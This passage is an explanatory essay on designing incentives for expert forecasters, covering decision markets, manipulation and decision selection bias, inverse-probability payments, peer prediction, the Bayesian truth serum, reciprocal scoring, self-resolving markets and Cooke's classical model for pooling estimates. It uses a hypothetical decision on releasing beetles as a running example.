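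There is little evidence from real organisations. The post about the bronze bull cites internal markets at Ford, where employees bet on whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it. Features with low and moderate prices did much worse than their prices implied, as one would expect if traders took the decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. But the researchers may have recorded losses on some bets that Ford had actually cancelled, which would produce the same pattern. Hanson's precautions probably make the bias small when a decision-maker can set the time of the decision and let insiders trade, but a government that expects important news just before it commits can't be confident of doing either.

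### How a forecaster can gain by lying

Traders may be able to change the choice they expect as well as respond to it. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%.

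Suppose the manager pays experts to improve the forecast. Each expert in turn may change the current forecast. Once the outcome is known, the manager pays her $10,000 for each point by which her change lowered the Brier score, or she pays the manager at the same rate if it raised the score. Raising the probability that A finishes on time from 0.6 to 0.7 would earn her $700 if A finished on time and cost her $1,300 if A were late. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she expects to earn 0.7 × 700 − 0.3 × 1,300 = $100.

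But if she is honest, the manager will hire B, cancel the market on A and pay her nothing. She does better if she corrects A's forecast and also cuts B's to 0.65. The manager then hires A, and the expert can expect $100. Her lie about B loses her no money, because the manager never finds out how B would have done. The manager gets a developer with a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of one with an 80% chance.

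Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010. In Chen and colleagues' account, they proved that no scoring rule can give every expert in such a market a reason to be honest if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. The problem arises even with a single expert. As *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates their result, a decision-maker who uses a symmetric scoring rule, one that treats all outcomes alike, cannot be sure of identifying and taking her preferred action. She can avoid this by giving a single adviser a share of the profit, so that both want the same choice, but she still needs a way to reward several advisers who disagree.

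Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether people exploit the opportunity to manipulate these markets. They recruited participants online and showed them two urns, each with its own market. Each urn held either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100, and the participants knew which. A computer then drew a ball from the urn with the higher price and cancelled the market on the other. When lying paid more than honesty, it paid about five times as much on average.

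People who traded alone manipulated the prices slightly. The worse urn ended up with the higher price in 21.8% of cases, compared with 17.4% when the computer drew from both urns and nobody had a reason to lie. When the experimenters paired each participant with a second trader, they found no manipulation. They conclude that the problem is not substantial in practice. But the margin of error in the paired experiment was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one they found with lone traders. Participants also earned only about $2.50 each, and people with more money at stake might look harder for a profitable lie.

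### Payment by inverse probability

Chen and colleagues show that honest reporting can be every expert's best strategy if and only if the decision-maker chooses at random, with some chance of taking every option, however bad the forecasts for it.

To see why, suppose one option has no chance of being chosen, and two experts disagree only about that option. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both, since they agree about everything that could affect it. If reporting honestly is strictly best for one expert, the same report is also best for the other, even though it misstates her beliefs. Dynomight proves a similar result for markets that refund all bets when the price ends below a threshold. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the refunded cases have the same incentives when they bid, so no payout formula can make both of them reveal what they think.

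If every option does have a chance, there is a simple remedy. Let f(a) be the probability that the decision-maker chooses action a, and let s(a) be the score an expert expects to earn for her forecast about a if she is paid in the ordinary way. The decision-maker pays the score divided by f(a). The expert's expected payment is then

Σ f(a) × s(a) / f(a) = Σ s(a)

where the sum runs over all the actions. The probability f(a) cancels. An unlikely action pays rarely but pays more, and the two effects balance exactly. The expert can expect the same total whichever action she steers the decision-maker towards, so she has nothing to gain from steering.

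In the hiring example, an expert who honestly corrects A's forecast can now expect to earn $100, even if the manager is almost certain to hire B. The lie about B is no longer free, because moving B's forecast from 0.8 to 0.65 worsens its expected Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225, which costs the expert $225. An expert who both corrects A's forecast and lies about B can expect to lose $125.

The same method removes decision selection bias. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) applies it to ordinary contracts. A contract pays $1/f(a) if the decision-maker takes action a and the outcome occurs, where f(a) is the probability of taking that action. Otherwise it pays nothing, and there are no refunds. Suppose coin B has the higher price and the organiser flips the higher-priced coin 99% of the time. If coin B always lands heads, a contract on it pays $1/0.99 with probability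 0.99. Before anyone knows what kind of coin it is, the contract is worth 0.59 × 0.99 × (1/0.99), or 59 cents. This matches the coin's 59% chance of landing heads, which is the figure a decision-maker needs.

Making some decisions at random does little without the larger payments. According to the post about the bronze bull, letting a coin toss settle 5% of decisions would weaken the link between approval and the state of the economy by only 5%. This is correct for bets at ordinary stakes, because almost all the money would still depend on decisions that followed the prices.

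The proof also assumes that experts care only about their average earnings and treat each report as their last. An expert who can report several times may still bluff at first and profit later from other people's mistakes.

### Why the remedy works worst for irreversible choices

Payments grow quickly as the chance of a bad choice shrinks. If the manager hires A only 1% of the time, f(A) is 0.01 and every payment on A grows a hundredfold. The expert who raised the forecast for A from 0.6 to 0.7 would then stand to gain $70,000 or lose $130,000, instead of gaining $700 or losing $1,300. Few experts would accept that risk for an expected profit of $100.

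The manager also risks large losses. If the experts cut A's forecast from 0.6 to zero and A is late, she owes them $3,600 at the ordinary rate and $360,000 at f(A) = 0.01. To keep that loss within a budget of $36,000, she would have to give A at least a 10% chance of the job. Chen and colleagues prove that the possible loss has no upper limit as this probability approaches zero.

A company that hires often might accept a slightly worse developer now and then in return for honest forecasts, but the government decides only once whether to release the beetles. Suppose the forecasts leave little doubt that the beetles will eat the crop, so that a release would gain $10 million and lose $60 million. A 1% chance of release would cost $500,000 on average. That average comes from a 1% chance of losing $50 million, and nobody could recall the beetles if the draw led to a release.

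The government's promise to follow the random draw is also hard to believe. Chen and colleagues admit that even a manager's promise to hire at random is "simply not credible", because managers prefer faster developers. If experts expect the minister to cancel the release when the wrong number comes up, they will treat the probability of release as zero, and they will have no incentive to be honest. They have less reason to believe the promise when the action is more harmful and permanent.

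Randomising also means sometimes acting against good forecasts. Teschner and colleagues tested a version in which the computer favoured the urn with the higher price but sometimes drew from the other. The prices were about as accurate as under the fixed rule, but the computer drew from the worse urn 40.2% of the time, compared with 21.8% under the fixed rule. The size of the gap depends on how much randomness they built into the rule, and they did not pay by inverse probability. Their result still shows that randomising makes decisions worse immediately, while its benefit depends on experts understanding the incentives.

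Delay raises all of these costs. The beetle market pays out after ten years. A trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 55 cents expects to make 10% if the release goes ahead, but a savings account at 4% interest would earn her 48% in that time. As Manifold's newsletter points out, people have little reason to correct a price in a slow market if their money would earn more elsewhere. The organiser could pay interest on the stakes. But if payments are scaled by inverse probability, an expert who may owe $130,000 would have to set that money aside for ten years, and the organiser would need a reserve for what it might owe her.

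### Randomising only small decisions

A government could use lotteries for smaller decisions but not for the irreversible one. Before releasing any beetles that can breed, it might put sterile ones on some farms for one season. It could open a decision market for each farm, decide by a lottery with even odds whatever the prices, and pay the experts within a year. Since f would be 0.5 for each option, payments would only double.

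This works if the small decision resembles the large one. Sterile beetles can show whether an adult eats the crop when the weed is plentiful, but not what a breeding population will do once the weed is scarce. The government would also be assuming that experts who forecast well for one season will forecast well for ten years.

Hanson suggests a one-sided lottery in *Decision Selection Bias*. A decision-maker would randomly reject, say, 5% of the proposals she would otherwise accept, but would never adopt one with unfavorable prices. This is much safer when action is irreversible and refusal is not. He expects the lottery to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but concedes that estimates of what happens with the proposal could still be biased, and those matter most for the beetles. A random refusal may also be irreversible if the weed is about to wipe out a native plant.

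Hanson has also proposed using a lottery less often. The decision-maker rolls two dice and tosses a coin to decide only if both show a one. Traders bet on what will happen in that case, and she uses their prices as advice the rest of the time. According to the post about the bronze bull, this makes influence cheap to buy. Suppose bets count in only 1% of cases, when a coin toss awards a contract, and in the other 99% officials follow the higher market price 80% of the time. A bad contractor who pushes up its own market price risks its stake in only 0.5% of cases and wins the contract through the officials in 79%. Raising the stakes a hundredfold would restore the penalty, but it would also bring back the huge payments.

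### Forecasting a proxy

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, remove the lottery by asking experts to forecast a proxy instead of the final outcome. The proxy is related to that outcome, but the decision-maker will observe it whichever option she chooses. She pays the experts for the accuracy of their proxy forecast and can then always take the best option. Because their pay doesn't depend on her decision, they gain nothing by manipulating it.

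The island trial could be such a proxy. It gives the right answer 80% of the time, so if P is the chance that the beetles are safe, the chance of a favourable result is

0.8P + 0.2(1 − P) = 0.2 + 0.6P

If the experts put the chance of a favourable trial result at 62%, the government can calculate that P = 0.7. The government pays the experts when the trial ends. A favourable result would raise P to about 0.9, so the government can use both the experts' knowledge and the trial result without waiting ten years.

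The method depends on knowing how the proxy relates to the outcome. If the trial were right only 60% of the time, experts who believed that P was 0.7 would forecast a favourable result with 54% probability, and a government that still assumed 80% would conclude that P was 0.57. The experts may also know something that affects the mainland but not the island, and they have no reason to mention it because they are paid to predict the result on the island.

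Wang and Pfeiffer assume that the decision-maker and the experts receive independent signals of the same quality, and that nobody colludes. In their simulations, each signal is right two times in three, and the experts learn to do about as well as a calculation that uses everyone's information. But the decision-maker learns how to turn their forecasts into a choice by seeing how her choices worked out over many earlier rounds. A government that can release the beetles only once would need to know in advance how to do this. Wang and Pfeiffer also describe versions for a decision-maker with no signal of her own. In one, she gives an adviser a share of the profit in return for the adviser's signal. In another, she pays two experts based on a comparison of their reports, which doesn't require an outcome.

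Secrecy is another way to avoid the lottery. York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, study a lender who asks villagers which of their neighbours will repay a loan. The villagers report simultaneously, without seeing one another's answers. None of them knows who will get a loan, so each has to allow for every possibility. Uncertainty about the other reports in effect replaces the lottery, and the lender can choose the best candidates. That uncertainty would be hard to maintain in a small panel whose members have published their views, or if everyone knew which way the minister was leaning. The lender also soon learns who has repaid, whereas the beetle panel would wait ten years for the result.

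### The case for a gatekeeper

All these designs take the list of options as given. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, considers what happens when anyone may add an option. Its examples are online organisations whose members own tokens and share a treasury. A proposal passes if the token trades at least 2% higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market.

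In one example, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting work that nobody needs. Traders think the token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. To get the proposal passed, the proposer has to hold the "pass" price at $1.02 by buying from everyone who wants to sell, and overpays by 4 cents on each token. If others sell 10 million tokens, the manipulation costs $400,000 and brings in $1 million. If the proposal fails, the organiser refunds the trades.

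A proposer can also create decision selection bias on purpose. Suppose a marketing campaign costs $600,000, and there is a 20% chance that a large exchange will join in. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if the exchange joins and $100,000 if not, so on average it loses $280,000. But if the news about the exchange will arrive while the market is open, traders expect the proposal to pass mainly when the news is good, so they price it mostly on the $1.2 million outcome. The proposer therefore gains by asking for a decision before the details are settled.

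Threats are harder to deal with, because the prices can be correct. A firm that supports trading in the token demands $500,000 for services worth $100,000, and says it will withdraw if the members refuse. The threat lowers the "fail" price to $0.965, so the proposal passes with the token at only $0.99. No trader can make money by moving these prices. The members would have been better off with a known policy of ignoring threats, but an organisation that always follows the higher price can't adopt one.

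The post recommends having human reviewers reject vague proposals and threats before trading begins. It identifies no other defence that covers every attack, and accepts the risk that reviewers could admit their own harmful proposals and block everyone else's. One forum commenter considers the danger from harmful proposals mostly theoretical. Members who saw a proposal extract 1% or 2% of the organisation's value would expect more of the same and mark the token down by 5% or 10%, so the proposal would fail. The poster replies that passing one bad proposal may only reveal that the organisation was already vulnerable, without making the next one more likely to pass.

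The reply has some force where the same members vote on many proposals and can learn from each, but less where there is only one decision. If members find that their reviewers let through a bad grant, they can replace those reviewers before the next proposal. A government could also replace reviewers who approved a misleading question about the beetles, but by then the beetles would be breeding and the decision could not be reversed.

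## Rewarding judgment when no outcome will be observed

In a decision market, an expert earns nothing for what she knows about the option the government rejects, and in the beetle case she would wait ten years for any payment. Peer prediction methods avoid both problems by paying her according to how her report compares with other people's reports instead of with an outcome. The government could ask its entomologists about both options and pay them the same week.

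The simplest method rewards matching answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 methods and begins with a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same word. It was a cheap way to label pictures, but it gave players no reason to use what they alone knew. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

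### Peer prediction

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed paying a respondent for how well her answer predicts someone else's. Suppose again that the beetles are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each entomologist runs her own tests and reaches a favourable or an unfavourable finding, which is right 80% of the time. One who has a favourable finding thinks the beetles are 80% likely to be safe, so the chance that a colleague also has a favourable finding is

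0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The chance that a randomly chosen colleague has a favourable finding is 68% if an expert's own finding is favourable and 32% if it is unfavourable. The government asks each expert for her finding and converts it into the matching forecast that the colleague will say "favourable". It then applies the Brier score, where lower is better, using the colleague's answer in place of the outcome. If the colleague is honest, an expert with a favourable finding can expect a score of 0.22 if she reports it truthfully and 0.35 if she lies, so she does better by telling the truth.

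Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. But there are other equilibria. If all the experts say "favourable" whatever they found, the government learns nothing, yet each expert's penalty is (1 − 0.68)², or about 0.10, which is less than half the penalty for honesty.

People do find these equilibria. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had people recruited online play a peer prediction game for many rounds and showed them the payment for each combination of reports. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. A control group paid a flat fee was more truthful. Lehmann points out that the design favoured the flat fee, because the repeated rounds made coordination easy and telling the truth took no effort. Forecasting takes effort, and a flat fee gives an expert no financial reason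 to make that effort.

The government would also have to know the 50% and the 80% before it could score anyone. For a beetle that nobody has released before, it would have to ask the experts for those figures too.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works without those figures. It asks each expert for her own answer and for the share of the panel that she thinks will give each answer. An expert who gives answer k receives

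ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α Σ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the share of the panel that gives answer j, yⱼ is the geometric average of the shares that the panel predicted, pⱼ is the share that she predicted herself, and the sum runs over all the answers. The weight α is any positive number. Higher scores are better. The first term rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than the panel predicted. The second is a penalty for predicting the split badly, and it is zero if she gets the split exactly right.

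The first term encourages honesty because people treat their own view as evidence about other people's. An expert with an unfavourable finding expects such findings to be more common than the average prediction of her colleagues, since some of them have favourable findings.

Suppose the beetles are in fact dangerous and the panel is large, so that 80% of its members have unfavourable findings. They predict that 68% of the panel will say "unfavourable", while the rest predict 32%. With α set to 1, honest experts get these scores:

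| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 80% | 58% | 0.313 | −0.036 | 0.277 |
| Favourable | 20% | 37% | −0.621 | −0.488 | −1.109 |

Geometric averages needn't add up to 100%. An expert with an unfavourable finding thinks it 80% likely that the beetles are dangerous. Her expected first term is about 0.13 (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 0.621) if she is honest, and −0.43 if she says "favourable". A minority answer can still do well. If 30% of the panel gave it and the average prediction was 20%, its first term would be ln 1.5, or 0.41.

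The original method needs a large panel because it compares predictions with actual shares, though later versions work with as few as two people. The original method also doesn't stop collusion. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, both terms are zero. When α is 1, an honest panel's scores also add up to zero, so colluding doesn't lower the experts' average score, and it removes the risk of scoring −1.109.

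Hardly anyone has tested whether the serum's formula itself makes people honest. Most studies don't explain it and just tell respondents that they will earn most by being truthful, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This worked quite well in an experiment by Weaver and Prelec. People asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would give to charity said 77%, while those also told that the serum rewarded truthfulness said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when they had to hand over the money. But the promise might have had the same effect with any formula, or none, and it is false if other respondents lie. Another of their experiments provides better evidence for the formula itself. Respondents heard no such promise but saw their scores after each question, and their accuracy improved as they went on.

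Zhou and colleagues used the serum for experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices, a task closer to the government's problem. According to Lehmann, a forecast that the oil price in Australia would rise by 11% to 25% earned a high score, as did a forecast of 51% or more, but a forecast between the two earned a negative score. No sensible measure of accuracy would rank the middle forecast below both of the others, so Lehmann infers that the experts didn't meet the serum's assumptions.

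### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give forecasters a task that is easier to explain. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate. She pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to be skilled and careful, their best guess about its median is their best guess about the truth.

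Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize if they all agree. They could win by all saying zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the modelling, the others can win only by doing it too. To make forecasters expect this effort from each other, Karger and colleagues suggest choosing people who care about their reputations, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to discussions, and keeping the membership of each group secret.

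An expert might still leave out information she thinks the other group lacks, such as an article in a language few people read. The proposed solution is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the government may have only ten entomologists in each group, which would raise the chance to 35%.

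An experiment in June 2021 compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring. The 1,284 participants, recruited online, were asked to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price and the number of new COVID-19 cases in New York. One group was told that the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100. A second group was told that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the third group, winners were drawn by lot.

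On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, ordinary scoring did somewhat better, at −0.61 against −0.51.

This shows that people will work to match a panel they respect. It is weaker evidence about two groups scored only against each other, because the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. Lehmann adds that participants may have trusted the superforecasters' judgment far more than their own, which would give them a stronger reason to be honest than a group of equals would.

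### Estimates that nobody could check

The second study did use two groups of equals. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die under each of eleven policies and two combinations. The forecasters were told to assume that each policy began immediately and that everything else stayed the same. This instruction guards against decision selection bias, since a forecaster might otherwise take a mask mandate as a sign that the epidemic had become worse.

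After two weeks, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They thought combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives in 2020, more than 40,000. They ranked a $20 billion prize for a vaccine last.

Nobody can say how many people would have died under policies that the government never adopted. Later studies of similar measures found that banning large gatherings did relatively little, as the teams had judged. But several found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the teams had ranked those as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the version the teams ranked was considerably stricter than many of the recommendations and requirements in effect in the United States.

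The forecasts that assumed no new policy could be compared with events. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but about 379,000 people died, a number the forecasters had considered high but possible. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. No one could have inferred such large errors about the epidemic from how closely the forecasters agreed about policies.

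Some forecasters also adjusted their answers to suit the scoring. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their answers had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market that compares each forecaster with a later participant who knows more.

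1. Experts arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports her own probability.
2. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The organiser pays the last k experts a flat fee.
4. She pays each of the others for moving the forecast closer to the one the last expert gave.

If an expert changes the forecast from q₀ to q, and the last expert's forecast is r, she receives

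r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

This is the average improvement in her logarithmic score, calculated as if the last expert's probabilities were correct. It equals the reduction in cross-entropy between the last expert's forecast and the current one. If she raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6, she gains 0.06 if the last expert says 0.7 and loses 0.02 if the last expert says 0.5.

The last expert's report can substitute for the outcome because she has seen every earlier report and has evidence of her own. But if she reported immediately after someone who had exaggerated, she would believe the exaggeration and move towards certainty. The formula would reward the exaggeration, since it pays more when two people agree on a near-certainty than when they agree on a moderate probability. The k experts at the end prevent this by adding enough independent evidence to outweigh any one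 person's exaggeration.

For the entomologists whose findings are right 80% of the time, honesty is strictly best once k reaches 6, according to Srinivasan and colleagues' formula. Small exaggerations would be harder to deter if the findings varied in strength across many levels instead of two. If neighbouring findings were ten times closer in strength and nothing else changed, k would have to be 26.

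The market has to stop at random because an expert who knew she was last could decide what everyone else earned. With k at 6, a government that wanted to score an average of 44 experts would give the market a 2% chance of closing after each report. The market would then collect 50 reports on average, but few insects have 50 specialists, let alone 50 with independent evidence.

This market protects against lazy agreement better than peer prediction does. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so the formula pays nothing. The experts could still all agree to report the opposite of what they believe, though Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible.

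They prove that honesty is an equilibrium under five assumptions:

- Experts reason perfectly, care only about their average earnings, and know this about one another.
- They start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen since.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different probabilities, so each expert can work out what the others saw.
- Once the truth is given, one expert's evidence says nothing more about another's.
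- Everyone knows something useful, but nobody has nearly conclusive evidence.

Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, consider using such a market to settle disputes in group decisions. They worry most about the assumption that traders share starting beliefs. Suppose the entomologists belong to two schools that disagree about how insects choose their food. If the last expert belongs to one school, members of the other are scored by a standard they reject, and honesty may no longer be their best strategy. Brown and McCormick also note that the proof assumes traders don't care about the result, but an entomologist who has spent her career on this beetle probably does. In an anonymous market, one person could also make all of the last k trades, which would then add no independent evidence.

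Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment. Lehmann describes two tests of simpler self-resolving markets that pay out at the closing price. In one, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as people in an ordinary prediction market. But so many failed a comprehension test that they may not have noticed any difference between the markets. In the other, which had only 78 participants, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

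### When skilled people are wrong together

If all the experts rely on the same flawed study, none of these methods will penalise them for it. Someone who has noticed the flaw will lose money by saying so unless she expects others to notice it too.

A tournament held in 2022 shows how large a shared error can be. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast threats to humanity, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some of the questions were about AI progress over the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that the superforecasters gave a 7.2% probability to the score AI later achieved on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the specialists gave it 25%. Both groups also gave less than even odds to the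 scores AI reached on two other tests.

If a forecaster had put the probability for MMLU at 50% and the organisers had paid her for matching the superforecasters, her squared error would have been 0.18, compared with zero for someone who copied them. Once the result was known, her Brier score would have been 0.25 and the copier's 0.86. Until then, the copier would have been paid more for a worse forecast. With an irreversible decision, the outcome that exposes this may never be observed.

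Supporters can reply that a flat fee doesn't correct shared errors either. Lehmann agrees that the flat fee is the right comparison, because proper scoring rules require an outcome. But a flat fee at least doesn't penalize experts for dissenting.

The best argument for paying by comparison is that it makes people work harder. In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, also in Lehmann's review, participants had to guess which of two boxes was the right one. To draw a marble from that box as evidence, they had to do an extra unpaid task. People who bet on their peers' answers did the task more often than people on a flat fee, though less often than people who bet on the right answer. Those who gathered more evidence guessed more accurately.

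Even so, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend these methods for science, policy or business yet. Most are too complicated to explain to the people who have to respond to them. The studies also rely heavily on online workers, who often did barely better than guessing and so had little knowledge to reveal. Reciprocal scoring is one of the few methods with promising results. A bonus based on it might be worth paying if the entomologists have separate sources of evidence, but if they all learned from the same few papers, it would mostly pay them for agreeing.

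### Letting a later panel decide

A government can also ask forecasters to predict a judge's verdict. It might ask them today what a panel of five ecologists will conclude in ten years about whether the beetles helped the region's farms. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly suggest that an organiser could put people she trusts at the end of the market.

The forecasters then predict the panel's opinion, which can differ from the outcome. In ten years, the ecologists will know what happened to farm income, but they will still have to estimate what it would have been without the beetles. If the government decides against releasing them, the panel will have even less evidence.

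What forecasters report also depends on whether the panel gives a verdict or a probability. Suppose everyone agrees that the beetles have a 70% chance of being safe and expects no new evidence. A panel that must answer "safe" or "dangerous" will say "safe", because that is more likely. Forecasters who foresee this will put the chance of that verdict close to 100%, and a minister who reads their figure as the chance that the beetles are safe will be far too confident. If the panel instead gives a probability, and the government pays forecasters for how close they come to it, the forecasters will report 70%.

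This works because people who reason well can't predict which way new evidence will move them. If a forecaster expects the panel to know everything she knows and weigh it as she would, the probability she expects it to give later, on average, equals her own probability today. If she believes 70% but expects the panel to be ten points too optimistic, she will report 80% because she expects that to pay more.

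An official agency may be easier to use than a specially appointed panel, since it already exists and publishes its findings. But the agriculture ministry that released the beetles would have an interest in finding that they had worked. Forecasters would be right to allow for this, so the minister would be reading forecasts of what her own ministry would report. An independent panel that hadn't seen the forecasts would be a better judge, because it couldn't repeat them.

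The panel could also meet before the decision. The government might give five ecologists six months to study the evidence and pay forecasters for predicting the probability the ecologists arrive at. This would be quick and would show whether further study was likely to change anyone's mind, but it couldn't reveal an error that the ecologists and forecasters shared.

### What the payments can repair

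These methods are most useful for options that nobody takes. When a manager chooses between two developers, reciprocal scoring pays experts for forecasts about both, whichever one she hires. Experts therefore can't raise their pay by steering her choice, and she doesn't need to use a lottery to make it. An expert who cares which developer gets the job still has a reason to lie. The manager also never finds out how the rejected developer would have done.

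A forester can pay her advisers now for forecasts about a harvest sixty years away, based on how well those forecasts agree, which gives the advisers a reason to be careful. It is less certain whether she can also use their agreement to decide whom to trust. Atanasov and colleagues scored forecasters against outcomes on resolved questions and against their peers on open ones. According to Lehmann, the combined score predicted who would turn out to be skilled better than past results alone, especially for forecasters with short records. But the peer scores were very informative in one of the two datasets and barely informative in the other.

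Where checking is possible but expensive, the government can reward experts without relying on their peers. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still works if there is only a chance that anyone will check the answer. With ten questions about the beetle and money for one field study, the government could collect all the answers, pick one question at random, study it, and pay the experts according to what the study found. The experts would have a reason to answer all ten honestly. This method can't help with questions that only a full release could answer.

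The methods are weakest when there are no comparable events. Reciprocal scoring relies on a group whose members have proved their skill, which they can only have done on other questions. Climate scientists forecasting rainfall after ten years of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) may all depend on the same few models, so they could agree closely even if those models were wrong.

Rare disasters are a partial exception, because payments based on outcomes give poor incentives there. A consultant whom a company will pay at the end of the quarter has an incentive to say that it won't go bankrupt, since she won't be paid if it does. Paying her now for predicting what other consultants say removes that incentive. Atanasov and colleagues studied forecasts of unlikely events in 2025. Compared with a flat fee, scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved accuracy about as much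 as the Brier score did. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival, as a supplement to scores based on outcomes. They argue that it would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

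## Weighting and pooling expert probabilities

Suppose the government has found a fair way to pay its entomologists, and ten of them will estimate the risk of releasing the beetles. They will probably disagree, but the minister needs one number to act on. A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. The choice of rule can determine whether the government releases the beetles, and the pooled number also depends on how analysts collect the estimates.

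### From the question to the pooled estimate

A structured elicitation starts with framing, in which analysts make their questions as precise as those in a scored forecast. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, advise them to describe a measurement that is possible in principle, even if not in practice. "Will the beetles damage crops?" might become "If the ministry releases 5,000 beetles next May, what share of the region's bean harvest will they eat in the tenth year?" In most studies, framing takes more time and effort than any other step.

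The answer format also affects estimates, especially of small risks. In one survey, members of the public put the risk of human extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in ...") than in percentages. In the discussion of this result under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter suggests that a percentage makes people think of numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on specialists, who had mostly formed a view beforehand, but added that researchers have hardly studied how people forecast low probabilities.

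Each expert then answers alone, so that the first or most senior speaker can't influence the rest. For an uncertain quantity, she usually gives three figures. She thinks the truth is equally likely to lie above or below the middle one. The outer two mark her 90% range, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest and a 5% chance that it lies above the highest.

Next, the analysts show the experts one another's estimates, often without names, and ask for their reasons. They want the experts to share evidence and notice when they have misread a question, and they don't press for agreement. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts exchange anonymous written comments over several rounds. Other analysts hold a meeting or interview each expert separately. Cooke and colleagues find that interviews reveal more of an expert's reasoning but cost more.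 They advise against mailing a questionnaire to a long list of experts and hoping enough of them reply.

After the discussion, each expert privately revises her figures or leaves them unchanged. The analysts then apply the pooling rule. They should announce the rule at the start, because a minister who can choose it after seeing the estimates can often pick one that produces the result the minister prefers.

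### Cooke's classical model

The simplest rules give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the 1980s to give more weight to experts who are better at judging their own uncertainty. Analysts test the experts on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know but the experts do not. For example, an entomologist assessing one beetle might estimate how much of a crop a related beetle ate in an unpublished feeding trial.

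The first score measures calibration. If an expert's figures are sound, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle one, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The analyst compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the observed shares, sᵢ, over N seed questions:

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

This is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a higher score is better.

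The second score measures how informative her ranges are. For each question, the analyst calculates Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the plausible scale that lies in each of her four intervals. Halving the width of a 90% range roughly doubles this score.

The product of the two scores determines an expert's weight. Suppose three entomologists answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100 and always put their middle figure at 50. Half of the true answers are above 50 and half are below.

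| Expert | 90% range | Answers outside it | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 to 70 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 79% |
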